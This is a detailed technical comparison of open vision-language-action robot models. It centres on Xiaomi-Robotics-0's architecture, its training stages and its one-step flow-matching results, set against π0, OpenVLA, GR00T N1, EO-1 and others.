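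Sujit and colleagues tested Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with five steps and with one. In simulation, they used Xiaomi's released checkpoints and gave both versions the same starting conditions. They also adapted the model to a real single-arm robot and ran 100 trials of each version on each of four kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer. The experimenter didn't know which version was running.

| Test | Five steps | One step |
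|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, short tasks | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO+, short tasks with altered scenes | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| LIBERO+, long tasks with altered scenes | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| CALVIN, five tasks completed in a row | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Real arm, four kitchen tasks | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| Time per chunk on an NVIDIA A100 | 170 ms | 90 ms |

In simulation, the one-step and five-step versions were equivalent within a margin of three percentage points. The real-arm result is less certain, with a 90% confidence interval that runs from a 2.9-point advantage for one step to a 3.9-point advantage for five. The other large models in the study gave similar results, while some of the smaller ones did worse with one step, mainly on long tasks.

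The timings imply about 20 milliseconds per step and 70 milliseconds for everything else. The action module therefore takes more than half the time in this set-up, although it does about 1% of the arithmetic. Much of that time could be due to software, since π0.5 needed only about 3 milliseconds per step on the same card with an action module of about the same size. Faster code might save Xiaomi's model nearly as much time as dropping four steps, with no risk to the movements.

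A single step works when the average of the suitable movements is itself a good one. According to Chen and colleagues, the expected squared error of an ideal single step equals the spread of the movements that would suit the given images, instruction and state. In the obstacle example that spread is 1, and the step fails. The spread is close to 0 when the images and instruction allow only one sensible movement.

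The spread tends to grow with the length of the chunk, because more can vary in a second of motion than in a third of a second. On LIBERO's long tasks, one-step generation did better than several steps when Chen and colleagues used chunks of 10 movements, but it fell behind as they lengthened the chunks to 20, 30 and 40. Xiaomi's LIBERO and CALVIN checkpoints predict 10 movements at a time, while its towel-folding robot predicts 30, so the good one-step scores in simulation may not carry over to towel folding.

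Another model with long chunks did much worse with one step than with two. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) used chunks of 32 movements on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. The success rate was 80.5% with one step and 93.2% with two, and further steps added less than a percentage point. The benchmark alone can't explain the drop, since Sujit and colleagues found almost no difference between one step and ten for the model X-VLA on the same tasks.

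*Urgent Actions Go First* (2026) also found that using one step lowered scores by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points on benchmarks where the models still had room to improve. That range probably overstates the loss somewhat, because it compares one step with whichever number of steps from 1 to 10 scored best, and the best of ten scores is partly luck. More steps didn't always help on those benchmarks either.

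Other developers change the training so that fewer steps are enough. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) covers 70% of the path in one step and the rest in a second, which it trains to predict the average direction over the remaining stretch. Chen, Ma and Zhao (2026) use a single step in *Mean-Flow based One-Step Vision-Language-Action* and report generation 8.7 times faster than SmolVLA, a small open model. *MambaAct* (2026) keeps ten steps but reduces the computation in each by replacing the action module's transformer with a different kind of network.

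All three approaches involve retraining a model, but reducing the number of steps in one of Xiaomi's released checkpoints doesn't. Anyone post-training the model to handle towels could therefore compare five, two and one steps on their own robot before trying anything more elaborate. If one step proves too few, two might avoid most of the loss in performance, judging by the RoboTwin result, and would still remove three-fifths of the action module's work.

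## How other open models join vision and language to action

Open robot models use at least four designs, including Xiaomi's two-part design. They differ in whether a separate network handles movements, what that network receives from the VLM, and whether the model outputs movements as tokens from a fixed list or as continuous numbers. The simplest design adds no network, and the VLM outputs movements the same way it outputs words.

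### Movements as tokens

*OpenVLA* (2024), a paper from Stanford and five other institutions, describes a model of this kind that controls one arm with seven numbers per timestep: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The developers divided each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins. They excluded the extremes from this range because a few unusually large movements would have made every bin wider.

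Suppose the range runs from −1 to 1 and the recorded command is 0.3. Each of the 256 bins is about 0.0078 wide, so 0.3 falls into bin 166, counting from zero. The robot would receive the middle of that bin, about 0.3008, instead of 0.3.

Each bin needs its own token, but Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, has only 100 spare tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary. Training then works as it does for text. The model receives an image and an instruction and learns to predict the seven action tokens one after another.

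The design needs no new layers, so software for training large language models works almost unchanged. Tokens can also represent demonstrations that disagree. For example, if half the demonstrations go left around an obstacle and half go right, the model can give the token for each direction 50% probability and then pick one.

Rounding reduces precision, as Xiaomi points out, but the loss in the example is small. If the range covered 10 centimetres of movement, the error within it would be at most 0.2 millimetres. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because OpenVLA outputs about six timesteps, or 42 tokens, a second on an RTX 4090, and the towel robot would need 420 tokens a second.

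### Compressing a second of motion

Models also learn badly from binned tokens when a robot receives many commands per second, so a faster graphics card wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) investigated why by training a small transformer to draw smooth curves through four given points. They sampled the same curves at 25 to 800 timesteps. The model did well at low sampling rates, but its error climbed steeply as the rate rose, until it just repeated its first value.

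The curves themselves were no harder, but when samples lie very close together, each token nearly always matches the previous one. A model can then get a low error by copying, which leaves it little to learn from.

Their method, also called FAST, compresses a chunk of movements before turning it into tokens:

1. It rescales each of the robot's numbers to a range of roughly −1 to 1.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use, to each number's course over time. This rewrites the series as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe the overall shape of the movement and fast ones describe sudden changes.
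3. It multiplies the strength of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number. In smooth motion, most of the results are zero.
4. It lists the slowest wave of every joint, then the next slowest of every joint, and so on.
5. It replaces frequent combinations, such as a run of zeros, with single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. This is byte-pair encoding, a common way of splitting text into tokens.

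For example, the four successive values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have wave strengths of about 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying these by 10 and rounding gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so the two nonzero whole numbers preserve most of the movement.

FAST cut the number of tokens needed to represent one second of motion from 700 to 53 for a shirt-folding robot that takes 50 commands a second. It used roughly 30 tokens per arm for each second of motion at every command rate that Pertsch and colleagues tried. The two-armed towel robot would therefore need about 60 tokens for each second of motion.

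They then built a version of π0 that outputs these tokens and has no separate action module. It matched the original π0, which uses flow matching, on tasks that included laundry folding, and took a fifth of the GPU hours to train. When tested in unfamiliar surroundings, it also followed instructions more closely than the flow-matching version, which often ignored them. Physical Intelligence was involved in both models, so it had no obvious reason to favour the tokens.

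The token version is much slower on a robot, though. On an RTX 4090, it took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, while the original flow-matching π0 took about 100. The token version has to run a 2-billion-parameter language model 30 to 60 times in sequence, once per token, while the original runs a 300-million-parameter action module ten times.

Some of that delay probably comes from the software. Two billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes, which the card can read in about 4 milliseconds, so reading them once for each of 53 tokens takes about 210 milliseconds. Better code could save a lot of time, but the token version would still take about twice as long as the flow-matching one.

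Developers can go lower by storing the parameters in fewer bytes or by producing several tokens per pass. *FASTer* (2025) does the second by predicting tokens in blocks. It also replaces the cosine transform with a trained tokeniser, which approximates a chunk with an entry from a learned list, then approximates the remaining error with another, and so on.

Neighbouring entries in these learned lists can stand for very different movements, so an off-by-one error can matter much more than in OpenVLA, where predicting bin 167 instead of 166 barely changes the arm's path. *ActionPiece* (2026) addresses this by training the tokeniser to keep physically similar movements close together in the list.

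### One transformer with continuous output

A single transformer can also output all the numbers of a chunk at once. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, converted OpenVLA to do this and called the result OpenVLA-OFT. They add an empty placeholder to the input for each number in the chunk, so eight timesteps of seven numbers need 56, and let the placeholders attend to one another in both directions. After a single pass through the transformer, a small network turns the final vectors into movements.

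On an NVIDIA A100, the original OpenVLA took 240 milliseconds to compute one timestep, while the converted model took 73 milliseconds to compute eight, or 26 times as many movements per second. Continuous output raised the average success rate on LIBERO by about five percentage points over binned output. This supports Xiaomi's complaint about precision, although the training objective also changed.

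OpenVLA-OFT uses plain regression, which steers the arm into the obstacle when demonstrations are evenly split between two ways around it. But Kim and colleagues minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error, so the network learns the median of the demonstrations rather than the mean.

If 60% of the demonstrations pass on the right (+1) and 40% on the left (−1), the mean is 0.2, close to the middle of the obstacle, while the median is +1, a safe route. The network lacks guidance only in an exact tie, when every value between −1 and +1 has the same absolute error. However, the network finds the median for each number separately, so the numbers may not belong to the same route.

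Kim and colleagues also trained a version that generates movements from noise by diffusion, a method closely related to flow matching. It succeeded about as often as regression but took 1.9 seconds per chunk with 50 steps. Each step runs the whole 7-billion-parameter language model, and each extra step adds about 38 milliseconds, judging from the timings. A small action module like Xiaomi's avoids most of this added time.

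The success rate of the diffusion version of Kim and colleagues' network on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 91% to zero when it used a single step. Xiaomi-Robotics-0's results hardly changed when Sujit and colleagues cut its five steps to one. The training target probably explains the difference. Kim and colleagues' network predicts the noise, and at the start the input is almost all noise. Subtracting the predicted noise leaves a tiny remainder, the movement, and scaling it up to full size scales up the errors too. A flow-matching network predicts the direction from noise to movement, so it doesn't have this problem when it uses a single step.

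OpenVLA-OFT had more trouble following instructions than generating movements. On a two-armed robot with three cameras, it reached for the object named in the instruction only a third of the time, the same as guessing among three options, because it had learned to rely on coincidental visual patterns in the demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues fixed this with feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. The average of the instruction's token vectors, *x*, determines a scale γ and a shift β, which then change every image feature *F*:

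$$F' = (1 + \gamma(x)) \odot F + \beta(x)$$

At least one other open model uses the instruction to adjust every layer of its vision encoder, so the instruction affects how the model processes the image from early on. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has no equivalent step. Its image tokens probably come before the instruction, and if so, they can't draw on it.

### Sharing the weights on purpose

*EO-1* (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that uses flow matching in a single transformer, whereas OpenVLA-OFT avoids repeated steps. The model starts from Qwen2.5-VL and sends words, image patches, the proprioceptive state and noisy movements through the same layers. Small networks convert the state and the movements into tokens. One output layer predicts words and another predicts the flow-matching direction.

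Qu and colleagues argue that a separate action module has to learn everything from scratch, while shared weights let knowledge of images and language carry over directly to movement. Black and colleagues, however, report that π0 performed better when the state and movement tokens had their own weights than when all tokens shared one set. The two teams used different VLMs and data, so neither result refutes the other.

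A shared transformer can also alternate between text and movement. For the towel robot, the sequence might be an image, the words "flatten the towel", a chunk of movements, a new image, the words "fold it in half" and another chunk. This complicates training, because flow matching adds noise to the first chunk, and everything after it would then depend on movements the robot never made.

Qu and colleagues therefore split a sequence with two chunks into three training examples. The first example ends with a noisy version of the first chunk. The second contains the first chunk as recorded and ends with a noisy version of the second chunk. The third contains both chunks as recorded, along with whatever follows them.

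Sharing weights adds time to every step. EO-1 stores the keys and values of the earlier tokens, so it doesn't process the images again at each step, but the graphics card still has to read up to 6 gigabytes of parameters each time. That takes an RTX 4090 about 6 milliseconds, so five steps would take around 30 milliseconds, compared with less than 3 for Xiaomi's action module.

That is an advantage for Xiaomi, but it shrinks to about 5 milliseconds if one step is enough. A separate action module therefore has the greatest speed advantage on tasks that need several steps.

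For another open model, X-VLA, LeRobot's *X-VLA*, a model card from Hugging Face's robotics library, lists 0.9 billion parameters, flow matching and a "unified Transformer architecture". "Unified" here means that one network controls different robots, using soft prompts, which are learned vectors added to the input. The term doesn't establish that the network uses all the same weights for images and movements, so X-VLA may not belong with EO-1.

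### An action module beside every layer

π0 is the closest relative of Xiaomi's design. Black and colleagues start from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google, and add an action module of about 300 million parameters, which they call the action expert. Both parts have 18 layers. In each layer, the movement tokens attend to the keys and values from the same layer of the VLM as well as to their own. The first action layer reads the first VLM layer and the eighteenth reads the eighteenth.

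Black and colleagues divide the input into three blocks: images and instruction, then the state, then the noisy movements. Each token can attend to its own block and earlier ones, but not to later ones. Because the images and instruction come first, they can't draw on the state or the movements, so the VLM's input stays close to what it processed in its original training. The state has its own block because it doesn't change between steps, which lets the computer store its keys and values too.

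*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) kept the sizes of both parts but changed their inputs. It converts the robot's state into text tokens for the VLM, which can then combine the position of the arms with the camera images before the action module reads anything. When the finished Xiaomi-Robotics-0 model runs, only the action module receives the state, so the VLM can get the arms' position only from the images.

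π0.5 also outputs a short piece of text before it moves. Given "clean the bedroom", the VLM might output "pick up the pillow", and the action module then works from that smaller instruction instead of the original one. The same VLM does both jobs. This helps with tasks that last several minutes, but generating the text takes extra time.

The training of π0.5 combines tokens with flow matching. In the first phase, the VLM learns to output FAST tokens, which makes training quicker. In the next, the developers add the action module and train it by flow matching, which generates actions faster on the robot. They block the action module from reading the FAST tokens, because these encode the movement it is supposed to generate.

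This combination keeps FAST's shorter training time and π0's shorter response time. In tests in new kitchens, π0.5 and a version of π0 trained to output both tokens and continuous movements followed instructions much more often than the original π0. Black and colleagues attribute this to the training on tokens. Xiaomi also teaches its VLM about movement before adding the action module, but at that stage the VLM predicts continuous movements instead of tokens.

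### What Xiaomi took from π0 and what it changed

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0 both connect a pre-trained VLM to a smaller action module, a transformer that starts with random weights. The action module reads the VLM's stored keys and values, and nothing flows back to the VLM. Both models generate continuous movements by flow matching and train more on noisy inputs than on cleaner ones.

The VLMs differ in more than size. PaliGemma has a single key-value head with 256 entries per key and per value. For each image or text token, π0's 18 layers therefore store

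$$2 \times 1 \times 256 \times 18 = 9{,}216 \text{ numbers.}$$

Xiaomi's action module uses only 16 of Qwen's 36 layers, but it can read 32,768 numbers per token, about three and a half times as many as π0's. Using fewer layers therefore doesn't mean that it receives less information. But π0's module can also read the VLM's earliest layers, while Xiaomi's starts at layer 21.

π0 takes ten steps through 18 layers, which makes 180 layer computations in sequence, compared with Xiaomi's 80. Most of the difference comes from the number of steps.

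Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and π0.5 both supply the noise level to every layer of the action module through adaptive normalisation, while π0 supplies it only before the first layer. π0.5 uses adaptive RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting the mean.

Xiaomi's action module is closer still to the one in π0-small, a 470-million-parameter model without a pre-trained VLM that Black and colleagues built for comparison. Both modules are diffusion transformers with adaptive layer normalisation, but π0-small's uses separate cross-attention steps to read the output of the network that processes the images and the instruction. Xiaomi's design resembles π0-small's action module connected to a VLM the way π0's action module is.

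Most later models, like π0, give the VLM and the action module the same number of layers. OpenTau's version of π0.6, the next model from Physical Intelligence, has 34 layers in each, with about 860 million parameters in the action module, and takes five steps instead of ten. Xiaomi returned to equal depths in Xiaomi-Robotics-1, so Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with its 16-layer action module, is the exception among these models.

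### Reading the VLM through cross-attention

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, connects its parts more loosely. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), the model has 2.2 billion parameters, including 1.34 billion in its VLM, Eagle-2. The remaining parameters, about 0.86 billion, make up 39% of the model, compared with 5% to 6% for Xiaomi's action module.

GR00T's action module is a diffusion transformer with two alternating types of layer. In one, the state and movement tokens attend to each other. In the other, they attend only to the VLM's tokens, which is cross-attention. If *A* stands for the movement and state tokens and *Z* for the vectors from the VLM, a cross-attention layer computes

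$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(A W_Q)(Z W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) Z W_V$$

The three matrices belong to the action module, so it can learn its own way of turning the VLM's vectors into keys and values. In Xiaomi's model, the VLM supplies the keys and values and stays fixed while the action module trains, so the module can learn only which of them to use and how to process the result. Cross-attention also makes it easier to change the VLM, because the two parts don't need key-value heads of the same size.

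GR00T N1 reads the output of only one VLM layer, the twelfth, so it cannot use information that appears only in other layers. Qu and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism when they describe EO-1 as free of "extra bottleneck components". NVIDIA reports, however, that a middle layer gave faster responses and higher success rates than the final layer. The computer can skip all the layers after the twelfth.

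This result raises a doubt about Xiaomi's choice of the last 16 layers. The final layers of a VLM prepare the next word, which helps little with moving an arm. But the result may not apply to Xiaomi's model, because NVIDIA compared single layers in a much smaller VLM and kept the language model fixed while training on robot data. Xiaomi first trained its VLM to predict movements, which may have made the last layers more useful for that task. Its action module can also read layer 21, which is not far past the middle of the VLM's 36 layers.

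GR00T N1 also handles different robots more explicitly, giving each type its own small networks to encode its state and movements and convert the output back into commands. A developer can add a new robot by training a set of these networks on that robot's data, without changing the large transformer.

NVIDIA calls the VLM "System 2" and the action module "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast thinking. The VLM runs ten times a second, and the robot receives 120 movements a second. Generating a chunk of 16 movements takes 64 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L40, so the action module presumably doesn't make a new decision for each movement. Like Xiaomi's "brain" and "cerebellum", the names make the two parts sound more independent than they are.

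### The designs side by side

| Model | Date | Starting model | Parameters | What the action module reads | Output | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | Prismatic-7B | About 7 billion; no action module | – | Tokens for 1 timestep | Weights, training code, data |
| π0 | October 2024 | PaliGemma | 3 billion + 0.3 billion | Keys and values from all 18 layers | Continuous, 50 timesteps | Weights, fine-tuning code |
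| π0 with FAST | January 2025 | PaliGemma | About 3 billion; no action module | – | Compressed tokens for 1 second | Weights, fine-tuning code, tokeniser |
| OpenVLA-OFT | February 2025 | OpenVLA | About 7 billion; no action module | – | Continuous, 8 or 25 timesteps | Weights, training code |
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | Eagle-2 | 1.34 billion + about 0.86 billion | Output of layer 12 | Continuous, 16 timesteps | Weights, training data |
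| π0.5 | April 2025 | PaliGemma | 3 billion + 0.3 billion | Keys and values from all 18 layers | Text, then continuous, 50 timesteps | Weights, fine-tuning code |
| EO-1 | August 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion; no action module | – | Text and continuous movements | Weights, training code, data |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | February 2026 | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | About 4.44 billion + 0.26 billion | Keys and values from the last 16 of 36 layers | Continuous, 4 to 30 timesteps | Weights, post-training code |

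Where the table gives two sizes, the VLM comes first.

Xiaomi's action module is the smallest in the table, both in size and as a share of the whole model. Developers haven't agreed on how large this module should be, and Qwen-VLA's is more than four times as large as Xiaomi's. A larger module can represent more complicated movements but takes longer to run at each step.

The last column may matter as much as the architecture to someone choosing a model to build on. Post-training code is enough to teach Xiaomi-Robotics-0 a new task, but not to change the connection between its two parts, because a new action module would need training from scratch on a large robot dataset.

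*OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) presents OpenEAI-VLA, which combines Qwen3-VL-4B, the VLM also used in Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with a diffusion transformer trained by flow matching. The developers have published the code for both training stages, and all the robot data for pre-training comes from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection. An outside laboratory could use OpenEAI-VLA to test action modules that read different layers of the VLM, training each version from scratch on the same data.

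## Training the two parts in order

The action module starts training with random weights, while the VLM starts with what Qwen3-VL learned from images and text. If both train together from the start, the action module's errors change the VLM's weights. Training on new data can also erase abilities a network already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Xiaomi dealt with both problems by training the parts one after the other. It first trained the VLM to predict movements while continuing to train it on images with text. It then froze the VLM's weights and trained the action module to use the VLM's cache.

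### Where the training data came from

The robot recordings in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* come partly from public datasets, including DROID and MolmoAct (the second shares its name with another open VLA). The rest are Xiaomi's own: 338 hours of Lego disassembly and 400 hours of towel folding, all steered by people. At 30 timesteps a second, those 738 hours come to

$$738 \times 3{,}600 \times 30 \approx 80 \text{ million timesteps,}$$

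or about 40% of the 200 million in the whole robot collection. This assumes that Xiaomi counted its own recordings at 30 timesteps a second. Cai and colleagues don't give the recording rate, but they run the robot on a 30-per-second clock to match the training data. At 15 timesteps a second the share would be 20%.

So the "general" checkpoint leans strongly towards two tasks, unless Xiaomi drew on its sources unevenly. It has also already been trained on towel folding before post-training for that task begins.

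Some of the 80 million or more image-text samples come from general collections of captioned pictures and questions. Others come from robot datasets, because a picture from a wrist camera looks quite different from a typical photograph on the web. The samples cover four kinds of task:

- **Grounding**, which means marking where a named object is. Xiaomi compared the output of three object-detection systems and used their agreement to set the labels.
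- **Questions about images.** Existing VLMs rewrote the answers to improve their quality.
- **Captions.** VLMs rewrote these too.
- **Embodied reasoning and planning.** VLMs generated material from robot recordings, such as questions about a scene, the steps of a task, or the path that a point will follow across the image.

Models therefore wrote much of the text. Cai and colleagues cite Qwen3-VL for the rewriting, so the VLM may have trained partly on answers from its own family of models. That would make its old abilities easier to preserve, but would also preserve Qwen's mistakes, because a model changes little when it trains on text it would have written anyway.

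While training the VLM, Xiaomi drew one image-text sample for every six robot samples. Sampling in proportion to the size of the datasets would have given a ratio of 1 to 2.5, so the mixture favours robot data. Pre-training took 40,000 steps of 32,768 samples each, or about 1.3 billion samples. If all of those steps were part of the VLM's training, the VLM trained on each image-text sample about 2.3 times and on each robot timestep about 5.6 times.

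### Three candidates, one update

A VLM outputs text, so to make it predict movements, Xiaomi added tokens to the end of its input: one for the proprioceptive state, one learned token for each of the T timesteps, and a learned score token. In a single pass, the timestep tokens yield N candidate chunks, and the score token yields a score for each candidate.

The method comes from Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*. Each score is a guess at how far its candidate is from the movement a person recorded, so a low score is good. Training corrects all the scores, but it corrects the movements of only one candidate, the closest. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which uses the same method, writes the loss as

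$$L = \|\hat{a}^{*} - a\|_1 + \sum_{k} \big(\hat{s}_k - \|\hat{a}_k - a\|_1\big)^2$$

where *a* is the recorded chunk, $\hat{a}_k$ is candidate *k*, $\hat{s}_k$ is its score and $\hat{a}^{*}$ is the closest candidate. The double bars with a 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose a chunk has two timesteps of one number each, and the recording is (0.2, 0.4).

| Candidate | Movements | Actual distance | Predicted distance | What training changes |
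|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 | Movements towards the recording; score down |
| B | (−0.3, −0.4) | 1.3 | 1.0 | Score up |
| C | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 | Score up |

The loss is 0.2 for A's movements plus 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 for the three scores, or 0.39 in total. If a robot relied on these scores, it would carry out C, which has the lowest predicted distance, although A is better. Training gradually corrects the scores.

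The next recording might show a similar scene in which the person went round an obstacle the other way, with movements of (−0.2, −0.4). B is now the closest, at a distance of 0.1, so only B's movements change. Over many examples, A can settle on one route and B on the other, whereas plain regression would average the two. However, a candidate that is never the closest doesn't improve.

Qi and colleagues tested the method, with five candidates and squared distances, on a humanoid robot that loads a plate into a dishwasher. The robot placed the plate in 7 of 10 attempts with this method, compared with 5 of 10 with a diffusion model and 5 of 10 with plain regression. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck.

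The method of choosing among candidates made a much clearer difference. Picking one at random cut the successes to 3 of 10, and averaging all five gave none. Sticking with a single candidate throughout gave no successes in one test and one success in another.

The candidates had specialised in different phases of the task. One mostly handled reaching and handing the plate over, and another mostly handled grasping. This may explain why averaging the candidates hurt performance so much, whereas Pan and colleagues found that averaging 64 noise draws of a flow-matching model made little difference. Choice Policies corrects a candidate only in situations where it comes closest to the demonstrated movement, so the average combines one well-trained movement with several poor ones.

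### Why Xiaomi discards the predictions

The robot is not meant to carry out any of these candidate movements. When the action module starts training, Xiaomi removes the state, timestep and score tokens from the VLM's input, leaving only the images and the instruction.

The effect on the keys and values remains. To predict a movement, the added tokens had to get information about the scene through attention, from the keys and values of the images and the instruction. Training therefore led the VLM to encode useful information in those keys and values, such as how far the gripper is from the edge of the towel. The action module later reads the same kind of information from layers 21 to 36.

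Removing the added tokens doesn't change the keys and values for a given set of images and a given instruction, because those tokens came last and Qwen's tokens can't attend to later ones.

Xiaomi then trains the action module from scratch on all the robot data, with the flow-matching loss. The VLM's weights don't change at this stage, so it can't lose any of its abilities. Keeping them fixed also saves a lot of computation, since calculating the changes to a network's weights usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it.

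Freezing the VLM works only if its cache already contains the information a robot needs. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) froze Google's PaliGemma, a VLM that had never trained on robot data, and trained only the new parts of a π0-style model. The model scored 0% on tasks such as folding shirts. Xiaomi's freeze therefore probably works because its VLM was first trained on candidate movements, though the two projects used different VLMs and data.

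The drawback of freezing the VLM is that it can't adapt to the action module. If more detail about a towel's corner would help the action module, for example, the VLM can't learn to provide it until post-training.

### Two ways to train both parts at once

The alternatives differ in what they do with gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Suppose an action token gives an image patch an attention weight of 0.5 and the patch's value is 3. The patch then contributes 1.5 to the token's output. If the output should have been higher, training can increase the attention weight, the value or both. But the VLM produces the value, so increasing it means changing the VLM's parameters, including those it uses to answer questions.

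In joint training, the action module learns by flow matching while the VLM learns to predict text and movement tokens. Training also adjusts the VLM's weights to reduce the action module's errors.

Driess and colleagues, who work at Physical Intelligence, propose blocking those errors, which they call knowledge insulation. In each attention layer, the result for the action tokens becomes

$$\text{output} = P_{ab}\,\text{sg}(V_{\text{VLM}}) + P_{aa}\,V_{\text{action}}$$

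$P_{ab}$ contains the attention weights that the action tokens give to the VLM's tokens, and $P_{aa}$ contains the weights they give to one another. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves the VLM's values unchanged but treats them as constants when training calculates how to adjust the parameters. It does the same to the VLM's keys inside $P_{ab}$. In the example, the patch still contributes 1.5, but only the action module can change in response to the error.

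The VLM still has to learn about movement, so it trains on FAST's compressed movement tokens together with ordinary images and text. As in π0.5, the action module can't read the FAST tokens.

| Method | What changes the VLM | Do the action module's errors reach it? | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Flow-matching errors | Yes | Together |
| Joint training | Text, movement tokens and flow-matching errors | Yes | Together |
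| Knowledge insulation | Text and movement tokens | No | Together |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Text and candidate movements | No, because the VLM is frozen | VLM first |

In a table-clearing test, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Insulation adds about 20% to the computation in training, but the insulated model still needed less computation overall.

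The evidence for blocking gradients is less clear than the evidence for adding movement tokens and image-text data. When a robot had to put household items into a drawer in an unfamiliar room, the model trained jointly without the block followed instructions less well than the model with it. On the table-clearing task, however, the jointly trained model did well when it trained on a single type of robot. It also followed instructions well when the training data included images with text. Removing those data hurt it more than it hurt the model with blocked gradients, so blocking gradients and adding image-text data can partly replace each other.

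The gain was small on other tests. On tabletop tasks with the DROID robot, Driess and colleagues' model scored 0.55 ± 0.09, against 0.49 ± 0.09 for π0. On LIBERO's long tasks, their model scored 85.8% and π0 scored 85.2%.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 blocks the same errors as knowledge insulation, but does so by training the two parts at different times. This is simple to build, but all the robot data must go through the VLM twice, once to train it and once to supply the action module with a cache. Xiaomi's next model trains both parts together and keeps the candidate movements and the image-text data.

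*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) protects the VLM by duplicating it. One copy of Qwen3-VL-4B stays frozen, while the other learns to control the robot and reads the frozen copy's keys and values. The average success rate on four simulated WidowX tasks rose from 55% with one trainable copy to about 65% with both. However, the robot has to run two VLMs for every chunk, and one VLM already accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic in Xiaomi's model.

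### Does the model match Qwen?

Xiaomi's project page claims that the pre-trained model "matches the performance of the underlying pre-trained VLM". Cai and colleagues tested this on ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Reasoning about physical situations | 400 | 40.0 | 40.8 | +0.8 |
| SEED-Bench | Image details and spatial relations | 14,233 | 78.8 | 78.6 | −0.2 |
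| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 9,000 | 89.7 | 88.5 | −1.2 |
| AI2D | Scientific diagrams | 3,088 | 81.6 | 78.7 | −2.9 |
| MMBench | General ability | 4,329 | 88.7 | 84.4 | −4.3 |
| MME | Perception and cognition | 2,374 | 87.1 | 81.8 | −5.3 |
| MMMU | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 900 | 51.7 | 46.2 | −5.5 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 1,731 | 78.0 | 72.0 | −6.0 |
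| ScienceQA | Science questions | 2,017 | 92.7 | 79.4 | −13.3 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 2,500 | 76.8 | 59.2 | −17.6 |

The project page's word "matches" is fair for the first three rows but wrong for the last two. On ScienceQA, the share of wrong answers nearly tripled, from 7.3% to 20.6%. The average over all ten benchmarks fell by 5.6 points. Cai and colleagues more carefully describe the model as "trailing slightly" on most of the general benchmarks, but that still understates a drop of 17.6 points.

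The gain on ERQA is 0.8 points, or about three questions on a 400-question test, which is well within the range of chance. The Xiaomi-Robotics-0 paper calls the gain surprising and suggests that it comes from the image-text data made from robot recordings. The result does show that the model could still reason about physical scenes after the training, which is the more useful finding for a robot.

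The losses are mostly in subjects that have little to do with moving objects. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes a similar pattern in OpenVLA, which was trained on robot data alone. OpenVLA was much worse than the VLM it started from at recognising traffic signs, arrows, public information symbols and weather, but just as good at recognising colours, which robot instructions often mention.

Part of the drop on ChartQA may come from the format of the answers. The failures that Cai and colleagues show include counting questions answered in words instead of digits, as well as real arithmetic errors on crowded charts.

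Xiaomi's model scores higher than MolmoAct, another VLA trained on images with text, on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception is ScienceQA, where MolmoAct scored 91.1. MolmoAct starts from a different VLM, so the scores don't show which training method preserves more of the VLM's original abilities.

### What a score of zero means

Cai and colleagues also trained a version without image-text data, and it scored 0.0 on all ten benchmarks. Yu and colleagues independently found nearly the same thing when they trained Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data alone: its POPE score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

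A lack of knowledge alone would not produce scores this low. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model guessing at random would get about half of them right. A score of zero means that the model no longer gives answers the test can count. It does not show whether the model has also lost the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

There is good evidence that a model's ability to produce text breaks down after robot training. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained only on robot data as "murmuring" when asked a question. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even when given no pictures.

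Some knowledge can survive this. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, asked π0.5 to describe robot scenes. The model produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" but could not form a proper description.

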